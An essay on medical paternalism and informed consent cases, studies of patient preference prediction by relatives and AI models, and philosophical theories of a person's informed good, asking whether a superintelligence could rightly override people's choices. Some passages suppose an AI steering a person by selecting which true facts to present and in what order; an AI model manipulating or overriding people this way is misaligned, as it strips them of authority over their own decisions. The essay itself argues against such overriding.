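In 1959 William Spence, a neurosurgeon in Washington, operated on the spine of Jerry Canterbury, a nineteen-year-old clerk with severe back pain. Spence had not mentioned a risk of paralysis, which he later put at about one per cent. The day after the operation, Canterbury fell from his hospital bed and lost the use of his legs. He never fully recovered. Spence testified that telling patients about the risk might deter them from surgery they needed.

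In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that a doctor must disclose a risk if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to consider it significant when deciding on the treatment. Most American courts at the time judged doctors by what their profession customarily disclosed. The court said it was for the patient "to determine for himself the direction in which his interests seem to lie". It made exceptions for emergencies and for patients whom the information itself would seriously harm, but a doctor could not withhold a risk just because the patient might refuse the treatment.

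Britain took much longer to change. Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes, gave birth in Lanarkshire in 1999. Diabetic mothers tend to have large babies, and in 9 or 10 per cent of their deliveries the baby's shoulders get stuck. Her obstetrician, Dina McLellan, did not tell her this. McLellan thought the chance of serious harm to the baby was very small. She also believed that women who heard about the risk would ask for a caesarean, which she did not think was in their interests. The baby's shoulders did get stuck. Doctors took twelve minutes to free him, and the lack of oxygen left him with cerebral palsy.

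In *Montgomery v. Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court ruled in favour of the patient, Nadine Montgomery. British judges had mostly asked whether a responsible body of doctors would also have kept quiet about the risk. The Supreme Court adopted the American test, which requires doctors to disclose a risk if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to think it significant. It added that a doctor must also disclose a risk if she knows, or should know, that this particular patient would be likely to think it significant. For example, a tiny risk of numb fingers might not matter to most people, but a surgeon who knows that his patient plays the violin has to mention it.

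Mill's complaint about general presumptions helps explain why the second question was needed. A doctor who tells each patient what a reasonable person would want to know is applying a general rule that may not fit the patient in front of her. However, the Supreme Court held in *McCulloch v. Forth Valley Health Board* (2023) that doctors still use their professional judgment to decide which treatments are reasonable options. They must then discuss those options with the patient, who chooses among them.

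### How well doctors and relatives know what patients want

The philosophers had argued that doctors were unlikely to know their patients' values, and researchers have since measured how often doctors get those values wrong. Albert Mulley and colleagues collected some of the results in a 2012 report for the King's Fund, a British health charity. Doctors believed that 71 per cent of women with breast cancer would count keeping the breast as a top priority, but only 7 per cent of patients did. Doctors also believed that 96 per cent of patients considering chemotherapy would give top priority to living as long as possible, compared with 59 per cent of patients who did. The surveys were small, but a gap of 64 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

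Mulley and colleagues called such errors "silent misdiagnosis", because a patient who gets the wrong treatment for her values may never find out. They also reported that 40 per cent fewer men with enlarged prostates wanted surgery once they learned it could harm their sex lives. The doctors' knowledge helped these men by changing what they chose.

The largest gaps concern disability. In 1994 Gerhart and colleagues asked 233 emergency staff to imagine surviving a severe spinal cord injury. Only 18 per cent thought they would be glad to be alive, whereas 92 per cent of people who had survived such injuries said they were. In a 2021 study by Lisa Iezzoni and colleagues, 82 per cent of 714 American doctors said that people with significant disabilities have a worse quality of life than other people.

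These results count against the doctor's judgment, but they don't clearly favour the patient's. Someone who broke her neck yesterday has no more experience of living with paralysis than the emergency staff do, and she may be just as wrong about it. People who have lived with the injury for years have the relevant knowledge, which fits Gilbert's finding that another person's experience is a better guide than a description. But survivors may have lowered their expectations. A hedonist needn't worry about that if the survivors are in fact happy, but an objective theorist might say they have lost something important and stopped noticing.

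Relatives are often wrong about which treatments a patient would want. When patients cannot make medical decisions, a surrogate decides for them, usually a husband, wife or grown-up child. Surrogates are supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen, a standard called substituted judgment. To test this, researchers describe imaginary illnesses to people who can still decide for themselves, ask which treatments they would want, and ask their relatives to predict the answers. David Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed sixteen such studies in 2006 and found that surrogates were right 68 per cent of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient did no better than others, and neither did those who had discussed the patient's wishes beforehand.

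In 2001, Angela Fagerlin and colleagues had found one likely reason surrogates misjudge what patients want. The surrogates' predictions were closer to what they themselves wanted than to what the patient wanted. Grossmann's outsiders also gave some weight to their own tastes, but they knew what the other person preferred, while Fagerlin's surrogates seem to have been honestly mistaken about it.

In 2007 Shalowitz and colleagues tested a single rule for all patients, that a patient would want treatment if it offered at least a 1 per cent chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate. The rule correctly predicted patients' wishes about 78 per cent of the time, as did the relatives in the studies they used for comparison. That is better than Mill expected of general presumptions, which he thought were as likely as not to misfit the individual case.

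### Predicting the patient by machine

The success of such a simple rule suggested that a statistical model might predict patients' choices better than their relatives do. Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed surveying many people about the treatments they would want, then using the results to build a patient preference predictor, which would estimate what a patient would have chosen from facts such as his age and sex. Critics objected that even an accurate estimate would not respect him as an individual, because it would be based on what similar people want and not on his own values.

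Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, defend a personalised version they first proposed in 2024. They would train a language model further on a patient's own emails, medical records and answers to questionnaires, ideally with permission he gave while well. The model would advise his family and doctors, not decide alone. They had not yet finished and tested a prototype.

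In *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*, Starke and Jox (2024) doubted that a language model could reliably predict what a patient would want. Such a model is trained on text by millions of people before it is given anything the patient wrote, so it might fall back on the majority's opinion when the patient held the opposite one. Starke and Jox then helped to build a different predictor, using survey data on 1,811 people in Switzerland. They trained one model on basic demographic facts, another on information likely to be in medical records, and a third on richer information about what each person cared about. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) reports that all three predicted whether people would want resuscitation if their heart stopped better than their own partners did. The best accuracy was 70.6 per cent, so even the model with the richest information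 was wrong for about three people in ten.

Language models have scored similarly. Cheng found in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* that GPT-4 predicted about 70 per cent of choices between treatments. In one experiment, its accuracy rose from 53 per cent after five sample answers to 64 per cent after ten, then levelled off. Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues caution in *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?* that a model can score this well by learning what the average patient wants, without learning how patients differ.

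*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) reports a test of that ability, using people's moral judgments about which of two patients should receive a transplant. Language models hardly improved when given twenty of a person's own decisions. A small neural network trained on the same twenty decisions correctly predicted 82 per cent of the rest when people had to pick one patient or the other. The twenty decisions therefore contained enough information about the person, but the language models failed to use it. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and the kidney test from 2025, so neither result is strong evidence of what later models can do.

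The highest figure comes from a study of only 15 people. Asia Research News' *Speaking for patients who cannot speak for themselves* describes how they trained a system in four workshops by telling it which activities they valued and what they would give up for more time. They then worked through five cases, from a treatable infection to a terminal illness, and made each choice before seeing the system's recommendation. The recommendations matched their choices 86.7 per cent of the time. But the cases themselves shaped 76 per cent of the choices, so some of the agreement may reflect what almost anybody would choose. The sample is also too small to show that a machine would predict patients' choices better than relatives in general.

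Earp and colleagues explain why such a system is hard to check on real patients. Often no record exists of what an unconscious patient wanted. If doctors withhold treatment and he dies, he can never confirm that this was his wish. If he recovers, the illness may have changed his mind. So researchers ask healthy people about hypothetical illnesses and measure accuracy by agreement with their answers. But the research on spinal injuries suggests that healthy people are poor judges of what life after a serious illness would be like.

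Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that the personalised predictor is unnecessary if the patient's records contain evidence of what she would want, and unhelpful if they don't. Suppose Alice is unconscious after a car crash and will be completely paralysed if she survives. If she messaged a friend last month that she could imagine nothing worse than living paralysed on a machine, her family can read the message themselves. They can also see when she wrote it and whether she was joking, details a predictor might lose in training. If she never said anything relevant, the predictor will still produce an answer, which might sound just like Alice but would rest on what other people want.

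Marchegiani is especially worried about people who changed their minds. A patient might have repeated her church's teaching on life support for years and then confided her doubts to one friend. A model that favors what she said most often would probably reproduce the teaching. Marchegiani would prefer a search tool that finds the patient's statements on both sides and shows them with their dates and sources.

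The dilemma leaves out the possibility that a model could infer Alice's wishes from how she lived. She may never have mentioned life support but may have spent thirty years choosing independence over safety, in her work, her travels and her previous illnesses. An inference from those choices would be about her, even though no single message would contain it. A good model might draw that inference, which a list of quotations would not supply. Marchegiani's stronger point is that the family couldn't tell whether the model had done this or had guessed from what other people say. Earp and colleagues suggest that a predictor could cite evidence, such as an old email about a friend's father who had a stroke. That would help the family if the email really was the basis for the prediction.

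Patients who are awake can state their values, but a machine may not give them much weight. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) gave four language models two medical cases, one about cancer and one about heart trouble. In some versions the patient expressed a preference, for example that quality of life mattered more than length. The models rated how aggressive their recommended treatment was from 1 to 5. They reported taking every stated preference into account, but their ratings moved by only 0.5 to 1.1 points on average, or 13 to 27 per cent of the largest possible change. DeepSeek-R1's ratings always moved in the direction Basu expected, but Gemini 3 Pro's did so only 62.5 per cent of the time. The models' ratings also differed when the patient stated no preference, with GPT-5.2 averaging 3.5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet averaging 2.

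Basu ran each version only once and relied on the models' ratings of themselves. A small change may also be correct, since some treatments make sense whatever the patient prefers. But the models' different starting points resemble the old problem with doctors. A patient who says nothing about her values will get more aggressive advice from one model than from another, and she may not know that the advice involved a value judgment.

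### Would a superintelligence have the doctor's limits?

If doctors were disqualified because they didn't know the patient's values, a superintelligence might not be. Twenty years of the schoolteacher's messages contain roughly what Buchanan says a doctor would need to know, including the patient's history, commitments and ways of coping. Her system is closer to the old family friend than to the hospital specialist. Veatch's objection is also weaker, because a superintelligence could be an expert on marriages and savings as well as medicine.

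Medicine also provides a good argument for deferring to such a system on many questions. If Johnson refuses surgery because he thinks his toe will heal by itself, his opinion carries no weight against his doctor's. Likewise, if the teacher thinks the vineyard will make a profit in its first year and the system knows that vines take several years to bear a full crop, she should believe the system. Many bad decisions are probably mistakes like these, and a competent adviser could prevent them without overruling anyone.

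The case is different if Johnson would rather die than lose the toe. A superintelligence could work out how much the toe matters to him, perhaps better than he could, but if it matters as much as he says, this knowledge supports his refusal. To conclude that he is making a mistake, the superintelligence would have to know that he ought to care about something else, which more data about him would not establish by itself.

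Besides being ignorant, the doctors kept quiet partly because they thought patients who knew the risks might choose badly. Spence feared that patients who knew about the risk of paralysis would refuse surgery, and McLellan was sure that women who knew about the risk to their babies would ask for caesareans. Predicting those choices more accurately would only have given the doctors more reason to keep quiet. The courts said that the decision belonged to the patient, not that the doctors had misread their patients. Learning more about a patient does not give a doctor the authority to decide for her.

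Dax Cowart's case more clearly separates the question of whether doctors know what is best for a patient from the question of whether they may decide for him. In 1973 a gas explosion burned 67 per cent of his body. He repeatedly asked his doctors to let him die, and a psychiatrist found him competent, but the doctors continued the agonising treatment for months. He lost his sight and most of his fingers. He later became a lawyer, married and said he was happy, but he still maintained that the doctors had been wrong to treat him against his will. In *On Distinguishing Justifiable from Unjustifiable Paternalism*, Kopelman (2004) discusses his case and concludes that doctors may override a patient only if he is incompetent or a threat to others.

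A system that predicted in 1973 that Cowart would one day enjoy his life would have been right. A hedonist could reasonably say that the treatment served his interests if the good years outweighed the pain. Cowart could accept this and still object, because he thought that nobody else was entitled to make him endure that pain, however well things turned out. If so, even a perfect forecast would not have entitled his doctors to treat him against his will. Rejecting his view means claiming that benefits of that size can justify force, and medical knowledge cannot settle that moral claim.

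The success of preference predictors does even less to support overruling people. They are meant for patients who cannot say what they want, so somebody else must decide. When a competent patient has already made a choice that reflects her settled values, a perfect predictor would predict that choice. Given the teacher's messages, it would predict that she will buy the vineyard, so its accuracy is no reason to freeze her money. The forecast that she will regret the purchase is about how she will feel afterwards, and none of these medical studies tested whether a machine can predict that.

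Some ethicists deny that a correct guess is enough, even when the patient is unconscious. According to Marchegiani, Marco Annoni argues that respecting a patient's autonomy means acting on what the patient decided, and that a preference the patient never turned into a decision doesn't count. On this view, a living will has an authority that even the most accurate prediction lacks. The view seems too strict if it means families should ignore good evidence of what a patient wanted. But it explains why a doctor must still ask a conscious patient before operating, even if the doctor correctly guesses that she would agree.

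Predictions may also gain authority their designers never intended. Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* warns that if a personalised predictor were accurate enough, doctors and relatives might have a moral or legal duty to follow it, and could then no longer depart from it for the patient's good. Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, suggest using predictors to inform judgments about a patient's best interests as well. People would still have a judgment to make, but a hospital that feared lawsuits might find it safest to follow the prediction.

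## Whether your good is what you would want if you knew everything, 1979 to 2023

If Horace Johnson would rather die than lose a toe, medical evidence can't show that he is wrong to refuse surgery. Some philosophers think fuller knowledge could, because they hold that a person's good is whatever he would want if he knew all the relevant facts and reasoned without error. On this view, if Johnson would want the toe removed under those conditions, he is mistaken about his own good, however sincerely he refuses.

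The American philosopher Richard Brandt developed an influential version of this view in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He imagined a person repeatedly recalling relevant information, as vividly as possible, and at moments when it could affect what he wants. Brandt called this process cognitive psychotherapy. It needs no therapist and excludes praise, blame and pressure. For Brandt, a desire is rational if it would survive the process, and a thing is good if it is rational to want it. Someone who has feared all dogs since one bit her might lose the fear by thinking often enough about how many dogs are harmless. A desire that no information could change counts as rational, even if everyone else finds it odd.

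Brandt counted only the information available from the science of the day and public evidence. This makes a person's good depend on when they live, but asbestos was bad for the people who breathed it long before any scientist could have told them so.

### Railton's informed self

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, drops the limit. He imagines giving an actual person, A, "unqualified cognitive and imaginative powers", flawless reasoning about means to ends, and full information about his body and mind, his abilities, his circumstances, his history and the laws of nature. Railton calls this improved version of A "A+". He then asks what A+ would want A to want, or more generally to seek, if A+ were in A's actual condition and circumstances. The answer picks out A's objective interests, and something is good for A if and only if it would satisfy one of them.

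The simpler question of what A+ wants for himself gives the wrong answer, because A+ already knows everything and so has no wish to learn. If A's good were whatever A+ wants for himself, learning would never be good for A. Philosophers call this mistake the conditional fallacy, which is defining something by what would happen under a certain condition when bringing about that condition would change the thing being defined. The blog post *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) presents Railton's roundabout wording as a way to avoid it. The schoolteacher's informed self has no use for a soil survey, but she would want the teacher to get one before buying a vineyard.

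Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, which people often can't tell from how they feel, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, the fully informed version of Lonnie, knows this. He also knows how little Lonnie would enjoy clear fluids and what will happen if he doesn't drink them, so he would want Lonnie to want them. Tad, another traveller in the same state, happens to want water, drinks it and feels better. Railton thinks the best explanation of the difference is that Tad's wants matched his interests and Lonnie's didn't.

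Railton says that water is good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, tastes and surroundings, not because Lonnie-Plus wants him to drink it. Those facts are also why Lonnie-Plus wants him to drink it. Railton compares this with radioactive decay. A perfectly informed physicist might put the chance of a certain rate of decay at one in five, but would only be reporting a chance that the laws of physics determine.

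### What this does to Mill's premise

If Railton is right, the teacher has an initial advantage in knowing her own good, but not a permanent one. Her good depends on her tastes, her constitution and her prospects, and anyone with enough evidence and ability could work out what it is. A superintelligence could in principle do so without asking her, but it would need a model of her accurate enough to show how her wants would change with each fact she lacks.

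The theory is harder for a follower of Mill to dismiss than old-fashioned moralism, because it leaves so much room for individuality. Railton says that no one kind of life is likely to suit everybody, and he even accepts that some people may by nature need things the rest of us find repulsive. A superintelligence that applied his theory correctly would therefore judge the teacher's good by the teacher's own make-up, not by a magistrate's idea of how schoolteachers should live.

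Railton's account also fits the way people doubt themselves. When the teacher wonders whether the vineyard is good for her, she is probably worried that she knows too little about vineyards or herself, or that the thought of summer evenings has carried her away. She would worry less if she became convinced that she would still want the vineyard with all the facts vividly in mind. If she became convinced that she wouldn't, she would have a reason to hesitate, though it might not stop her wanting it.

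Her AI system's forecast of regret doesn't give her that information. At fifty-three she will know how three years of wine-making turned out, but not how three more years of marking essays would have gone. Her informed self knows both, and might see that the teacher would have regretted staying even more. In that case, her informed self would want her to buy the vineyard despite the coming regret. A system could have an excellent record of predicting regret without ever having been tested on predicting what an informed self would want.

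### From one person's good to instructions for a machine

In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on the dangers of advanced AI, turned a similar idea into a proposal for what a superintelligence should do. In his opening example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Handing him box A would respect his decision, but handing him box B would give him what he wants, which Yudkowsky called his volition. Mill's bridge example follows the same reasoning, but Yudkowsky wanted to extend it to all of humanity and to much larger changes than correcting one false belief.

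He called the result coherent extrapolated volition. The machine would predict what people would wish for if they were wiser and better informed, and act where those wishes agreed. Each of the several clauses in his definition depends on an assumption about these people.

| What people would wish if they... | What the machine must work out | What this assumes |
|---|---|---|
| knew more | How their wishes would change as they learned the facts | The facts lead to the same wishes however people learn them |
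| thought faster | What they would conclude with more time and intelligence | More thought would develop their values and not replace them |
| were more the people they wished they were | Which of their own desires they would rather be without, such as a drinker's desire for drink | A person with conflicting desires takes a side |
| had grown up farther together | How they would influence one another over a longer shared history | The influence would bring understanding and not mere conformity |

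The machine should also act only where it can predict people's wishes confidently and those wishes broadly agree. This assumes that people would agree about enough to be worth acting on. It should extrapolate their wishes in the way they would want, so it must be able to find out how they would want this done before it has settled on a method.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed the proposal at length in *Superintelligence* (2014). He thought it would be reckless to write today's moral beliefs into a machine that might shape the whole future, since some of those beliefs are surely wrong. He thought it safer to give the machine a method for finding out what to value. He defended this with a principle of deference, which holds that a superintelligence would be more likely than people to be right on most topics, so people should defer to its opinion whenever feasible. He also pointed out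 that somebody must decide whose wishes to include at the start, and whether to count children, animals or the dead.

Neither Yudkowsky nor Bostrom assumed that such a machine would manage people's lives. Yudkowsky thought people's extrapolated wish might be to run their own affairs, or even to have no such machine, and he wanted stopping the machine from acting to require less agreement than making it act. The proposal also differs from a theory of one person's good. The teacher, fully informed, might wish to spend everything she has on a sick sister, and a machine that carried out her wish might leave her worse off.

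Still, both ideas require a definite answer to what someone would want if they knew far more. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern observes in *Against utilitarianism* that the philosophers' criticisms of Brandt and Railton may therefore apply to Yudkowsky too.

### Objections that intelligence could answer

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the approach is unworkable. To say which of several lives would be best for her, a fully informed person has to know what each is like, and she can't learn that from a description, because some things have to be lived through. If she lives the lives one after another and remembers them all, the earlier lives change how she experiences the later ones. A bereavement that devastates her in the first life will not affect her in the same way in the fifth. If she instead forgets the others at the start of each life and recovers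 all the memories at the end, she is left with verdicts from selves shaped by different lives, and those verdicts may disagree.

Part of this trouble comes from having a human brain. A superintelligence could in principle work out what each life would be like for the teacher without letting one life distort its view of the next, and it could keep thousands of them in memory. Gwern complains that critics of these theories keep assuming that every possible mind would share human weaknesses. Sobel had suggested, for example, that an informed self might go mad under the strain, or might find its ordinary self so pathetic that it wished that self dead. Gwern also rejects the demand that the judge never make a mistake, since no way of making decisions could meet it. One of Gwern's readers argued similarly that nobody needs perfect knowledge of both days to say that Alice, who spends a day reading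 a good book, has a better day than Bob, who spends it being beaten up by angry baboons.

Informed-desire theories still have defenders. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, answers several objections, including that reconstructing people's informed preferences isn't feasible. Even if Fumagalli is wrong and economists can't reconstruct them, a superintelligence might be able to.

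But Sobel's conflicting verdicts remain even when memory improves. After thirty years among the vines, the teacher may care about weather, soil and silence, and think her old life cramped. If she instead spends thirty more years in the classroom, she may care about her former pupils and think the vineyard would have been an escape from them. A superintelligence could imagine both versions of her perfectly and report what each believes, but the reports would still conflict. A hedonist could break the tie by asking which version enjoyed her life more. Someone who thinks a person's good depends on what she would want can't break it that way, because the two versions want different things.

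Perhaps neither life is better for the teacher. Railton allows for this, saying that A+ may find several sets of wants equally appealing and that A's good would then be plural. Another of Gwern's readers suggested treating two lives as incomparable if some of a person's well-informed selves recommend one and some the other. This reply saves the theory, but it doesn't help a paternalist. If the vineyard and the flat are incomparable, the teacher can't be mistaken about her good in choosing either, so a paternalist has no mistake to protect her from.

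### Objections that intelligence leaves standing

David Velleman, writing about Brandt in 1988, pointed out that the same facts can be presented to a person in many forms, and that the form affects what she wants. The teacher could learn about a vineyard's finances from a spreadsheet or from a film of a grower opening a letter from the bank. Even if both were accurate, the spreadsheet might leave her keen and the film might put her off. Brandt asked for the most vivid presentation, but a film could vividly show either the dawn at the vineyard or its debts. Velleman added that no human being could know everything, so a person would need a different mind to do it. Many different changes to the teacher's mind might make this possible, and the resulting minds need not want the same things.

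Railton had seen a version of this problem and hoped it could be solved. People can often say how one new fact would change what they want. If Lonnie learned what milk would do to him, he would no longer want to act on his craving. Railton suggested that enough of these changes, added together, might lead to A+. But he admitted that this works only if the order of the changes doesn't matter in the end, and called that "a big 'if'".

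Velleman's objection becomes stronger if imagination is unlimited. An AI could generate every accurate presentation of the vineyard and predict the teacher's reaction to each. If she reacted the same way to them all, that reaction would settle the question, and Lonnie's case is probably like that. If her reactions differed, the AI would have no further fact to determine which one counted. It would also know which true statements to show her, and in what order, to bring her to whatever conclusion it preferred.

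In *On the limits of idealized values*, Joe Carlsmith gives an example of how hard it can be to say which influences count. An altruist discovers that a certain novel turns most of its readers into egoists and would do the same to him. The novel contains no falsehoods or logical errors. If his informed self has read it, that self is an egoist. The altruist may see the book as brainwashing, while the egoist he would become sees it as an awakening. We can't settle which process is right by asking which gets closer to an independent truth, because on the views Carlsmith is examining, what is valuable for a person is simply whatever the right process would lead him to value.

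Connie Rosati objected in 1995 that the informed self may be too unlike the actual person to have any authority over her. Norlin (1995), in a review, illustrates this with a woman who freely tells her friends their faults. To know how much this hurts them, her informed self must be able to empathize with them. If the woman herself lacks that ability, she may not care what her empathetic self recommends. Someone who hates chocolate likewise doesn't have to order chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-lover wants her to. Rosati also warned that so much information might change a person's character for the worse, leaving her informed self with traits the actual person finds repugnant.

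Rosati also doubted that a fully informed adviser is possible. People can easily compare two flavours of ice cream because the choice doesn't change their tastes. It is harder to compare a life of sympathy with a life of deliberate insensitivity, because each would turn the chooser into the sort of person who can appreciate it. An adviser who fully appreciated both would have to change character to suit each one, and might have no settled character from which to prefer either. Norlin replies that Rosati never shows that such an adviser is impossible, and mostly points to puzzles that arise in trying to imagine one. A superintelligence might well be able to understand both lives without living either. That would answer the doubt about whether the comparison is possible, but it would not explain why the teacher should accept the result.

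In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu defends the informed self by counting a person's ideals among the motives that make her who she is. If the tactless woman wishes she were kinder, her empathetic self is closer to what she already wants to be. This reply works for people who have the relevant ideal, but if she is proud of her bluntness and would hate to lose it, it gives her no reason to listen to her empathetic self.

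Carlsmith imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe wants to fill the world with tiny flowing mirrors that compute something ordinary Joe cannot understand. Ordinary Joe would rather have happy puppies, which galaxy Joe tells him would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith stipulates that ordinary Joe would agree if he went through the same enhancement, but ordinary Joe can't tell whether his enhanced self has seen something precious or gone wrong. Carlsmith doubts that there is always an answer, and concludes that people have to decide for themselves how much authority to give such hypothetical selves.

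Velleman's and Rosati's objections, and what is left of Sobel's, limit the threat to Mill's argument but do not remove it. Any sensible way of informing Lonnie would support his drinking water, and he would see why as soon as someone told him. Many everyday choices about medicines, loans and leases are probably similar, and a superintelligence could know better than the person which option serves her. The objections are strongest against verdicts about what kind of person to become, and the vineyard decision is partly about that.

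### Mistaken by one's own lights

If Dworkin's well-informed motorcyclist is making a mistake about values when he rides without a helmet, it isn't clear by whose standard. In *Internal and External Paternalism*, Ben-Moshe (2023) distinguishes internal paternalists, who judge a person's values by the value judgments that person would make under suitable conditions, from external paternalists, who use some other standard, such as the beliefs of society. Ben-Moshe thinks internal paternalism is easier to justify.

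A doctor acts as an external paternalist when he gives blood to a Jehovah's Witness against the patient's will because most people think the patient's religion is mistaken. Ben-Moshe contrasts this with the case of Mr. R., a forty-two-year-old married man with three children. A horse threw him during a competition, and he landed on his head and shattered the top two bones of his neck. He will need a wheelchair and a ventilator for the rest of his life. A few days later, with his mind unimpaired and his prognosis explained, he told his wife "we should let me go" and asked for the ventilator to be disconnected. But two years before the accident, they had discussed this possibility, and he had said that she and the children mattered most to him and that he would never prefer death to life, whatever his physical condition.

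Ben-Moshe imagines an intern who wants to refuse the request because she thinks the trauma has made Mr. R. lose touch with the values he has long lived by. She is appealing to what Ben-Moshe calls Mr. R.'s true self, meaning the fairly stable values he holds most deeply. The evidence for these lies mainly in his past. She could also appeal to his ideal self, the person he would be if he imagined his options more fully or made his values more consistent. For example, he might ask to die at once but also say he most wants to see his son's wedding next year. That inconsistency would be a reason to think he hasn't finished making up his mind.

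Rosati argued that even a person's own ideal self can seem like a stranger to him, and Ben-Moshe takes the worry seriously. He therefore also asks whether the person could come to recognise the standard's authority by deliberating. A change of mind caused by a blow from a hammer wouldn't count. If Mr. R. could reason his way from his present values to those of his true or ideal self, then keeping him alive for now respects his authority over what he values. If he could get there only by something like a religious conversion, the verdict is external to him in this second sense, even though it comes from a version of himself. Ben-Moshe thinks paternalism is easiest to justify when the standard is the person's own and he could also come to accept it.

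Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, had reached a related conclusion about Railton's theory. An informed self can't want the actual person to have a desire that would be irrational for her. So anyone who uses the theory has to explain how she could rationally acquire the recommended desire.

In practice, Ben-Moshe would let the doctors do little. They could refuse for now to switch off the ventilator, but they should not interfere with Mr. R.'s ability to think his decision through. They, or relatives acting with them, would need to know him well, talk with him at length and keep their own values out of it. Medical knowledge would help little. If he worked through the shock over a long period and still wanted to die, they should accept that this may be what he really values.

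The case for waiting is good, but it depends less on the true self than Ben-Moshe suggests. Mr. R. had never been paralysed when he told his wife that he would always choose life, and Mill distrusted judgments people make in advance about conditions they have not experienced. When Mr. R. asked to die, he had been paralysed for only a few days. Most people who survive severe spinal injuries later say they are glad to be alive, which is a reason to give him time whatever he said two years earlier. Death is also irreversible, while a delay lets him ask again next month. But delay has a limit, and by Ben-Moshe's standard Dax Cowart's doctors should probably have agreed to his requests long before his treatment ended.

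A superintelligence with all of Mr. R.'s letters and conversations could tell how long he had put his family first, how often he had acted on that priority and what he had given up for it. It would have much more trouble telling from those records whether Mr. R., who now asks to die, has lost sight of his values or changed them. Ben-Moshe admits that a person's deepest commitments can change, and that some people have none that bear on the decision. The best evidence is what Mr. R. says after he has had time to think, so even a paternalist who goes by Mr. R.'s values has to ask him.

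The patient's answer will be good evidence only if he reached it himself. Ben-Moshe has in mind a patient talking things over with his doctors and his wife, who can argue with him but can't predict the effect of every sentence. Suppose a superintelligence could find true considerations that would lead him to ask for life, and others that would lead him to ask for death. Then the fact that he *could* come to agree with its verdict by deliberating would show very little about whether the verdict was right.

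## Whether a person's endorsement and decisions make part of their good, 1986 to 2026

Mr. R.'s considered answer was evidence of what is good for him, and better evidence could in principle replace it. Some philosophers think a person's attitudes are more than evidence. They accept the constitutive claim that a person's standpoint, meaning what she values and is committed to, partly makes her interests what they are.

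Philosophers have meant at least three things by the claim that a person's endorsement and decisions make part of her good, and some would trouble an all-knowing paternalist much more than others. Dependence is the claim that nothing can be good for a person unless it connects with something she could care about. Endorsement is the claim that a benefit adds little or nothing to the life of someone who rejects it. Making is the claim that some questions about a person's good have no answer until she decides.

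### What a person could care about

Railton identified a person's good with what his informed self would want for him. In 1986 he also gave a reason for tying a person's good to wants at all. He wrote that whatever is valuable for someone must connect with what he would find at least somewhat attractive if he were rational and aware. To deny this would be to hold "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". Philosophers call the need for this connection the resonance requirement.

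Hawkins (2019), in *Internalism and Prudential Value*, works out how the requirement applies to things already in someone's life. Her example is Samia, a newspaper writer. Writing gives Samia no pleasure and leaves her depressed and drained. She sees no value in it and does it for the wage. It is hard to believe that writing is good for her in itself, whatever her friends say.

Under Hawkins's condition, something Samia is aware of is good for her in itself only if she responds to it positively at the time or has a lasting attachment to it. If she is unaware of it, it is good for her in itself only if she would have responded positively had she known. A response can be a feeling, such as pleasure or affection, or a judgment that the thing matters.

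Hawkins applies this only to goods a person already has. The idea of becoming a midwife might bore Samia, though she would love the work once she had trained. Midwifery could then be her best choice even if it is "one she does not recognize as good at all". A paternalist could therefore accept dependence and still push Samia into midwifery, as long as he knew how she would respond to it. Her disposition to love delivering babies is a fact about her that, like an allergy to penicillin, someone else can discover before she does.

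Dependence applies to everything that is good for a person in itself, so a paternalist can't ignore what people are like. But it gives Samia authority only as a witness to her own responses, which a superintelligence might predict better than she does. Some philosophers reject Dependence. Steven Wall and David Sobel defend a theory with subjective and objective parts, in which resonance has a role but some benefits don't require it. If they are right, paternalism is slightly easier to justify.

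### Benefits a person rejects

Ronald Dworkin, an American legal philosopher (not Gerald Dworkin), made a stronger claim. In lectures published in 1990 and reworked in *Sovereign Virtue* (2000), he contrasted two views of what makes a life good. On the additive view, friendship and achievement improve a person's life whether or not she values them, and valuing them improves it further. On the constitutive view, which he preferred, nothing improves a life in itself unless the person living it endorses it. *From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism* (2026) retells his example of a misanthrope who is deeply loved but thinks that love is worthless. In Ronald Dworkin's view, the love does not make the man's life any better.

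Ronald Dworkin's reasoning, as Clayton (2002) explains it in *Liberal Equality and Ethics*, was that living well means responding in the right way to the right challenge. A life is then a kind of performance, and the performer's motives affect how good it is. Somebody who plays the piano only because her father has locked the door isn't performing well, even if she hits the right notes. Endorsement alone is not enough, since a person can be wrong to endorse a life spent on the couch.

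The claim concerns only what things contribute in themselves to a person's good. A driver may resent her seat belt and still benefit from it, because it keeps her alive for things she does value. The claim therefore doesn't apply to much of ordinary safety law.

Will Kymlicka, a Canadian political philosopher, argued along similar lines that "no life goes better by being led from the outside". In a 1995 reply, Thomas Hurka asked how much value a thing loses when the person rejects it. On a strong version of the claim it loses all its value, and on a weak version only some. Suppose the schoolteacher's life in the flat would be worth 10 to her if she embraced it, and life at the vineyard, which she does embrace, would be worth 6. Let *k* be the share of the flat's value that survives if someone forces it on her. Forcing her leaves her better off only if 10*k* is more than 6, so *k* must be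 above 0.6. On the strong version *k* is zero, so forcing a good on someone for its own sake never helps. On the weak version, whether it helps depends on the case. The figures are invented, but a system able to predict her resentment could try to make this comparison.

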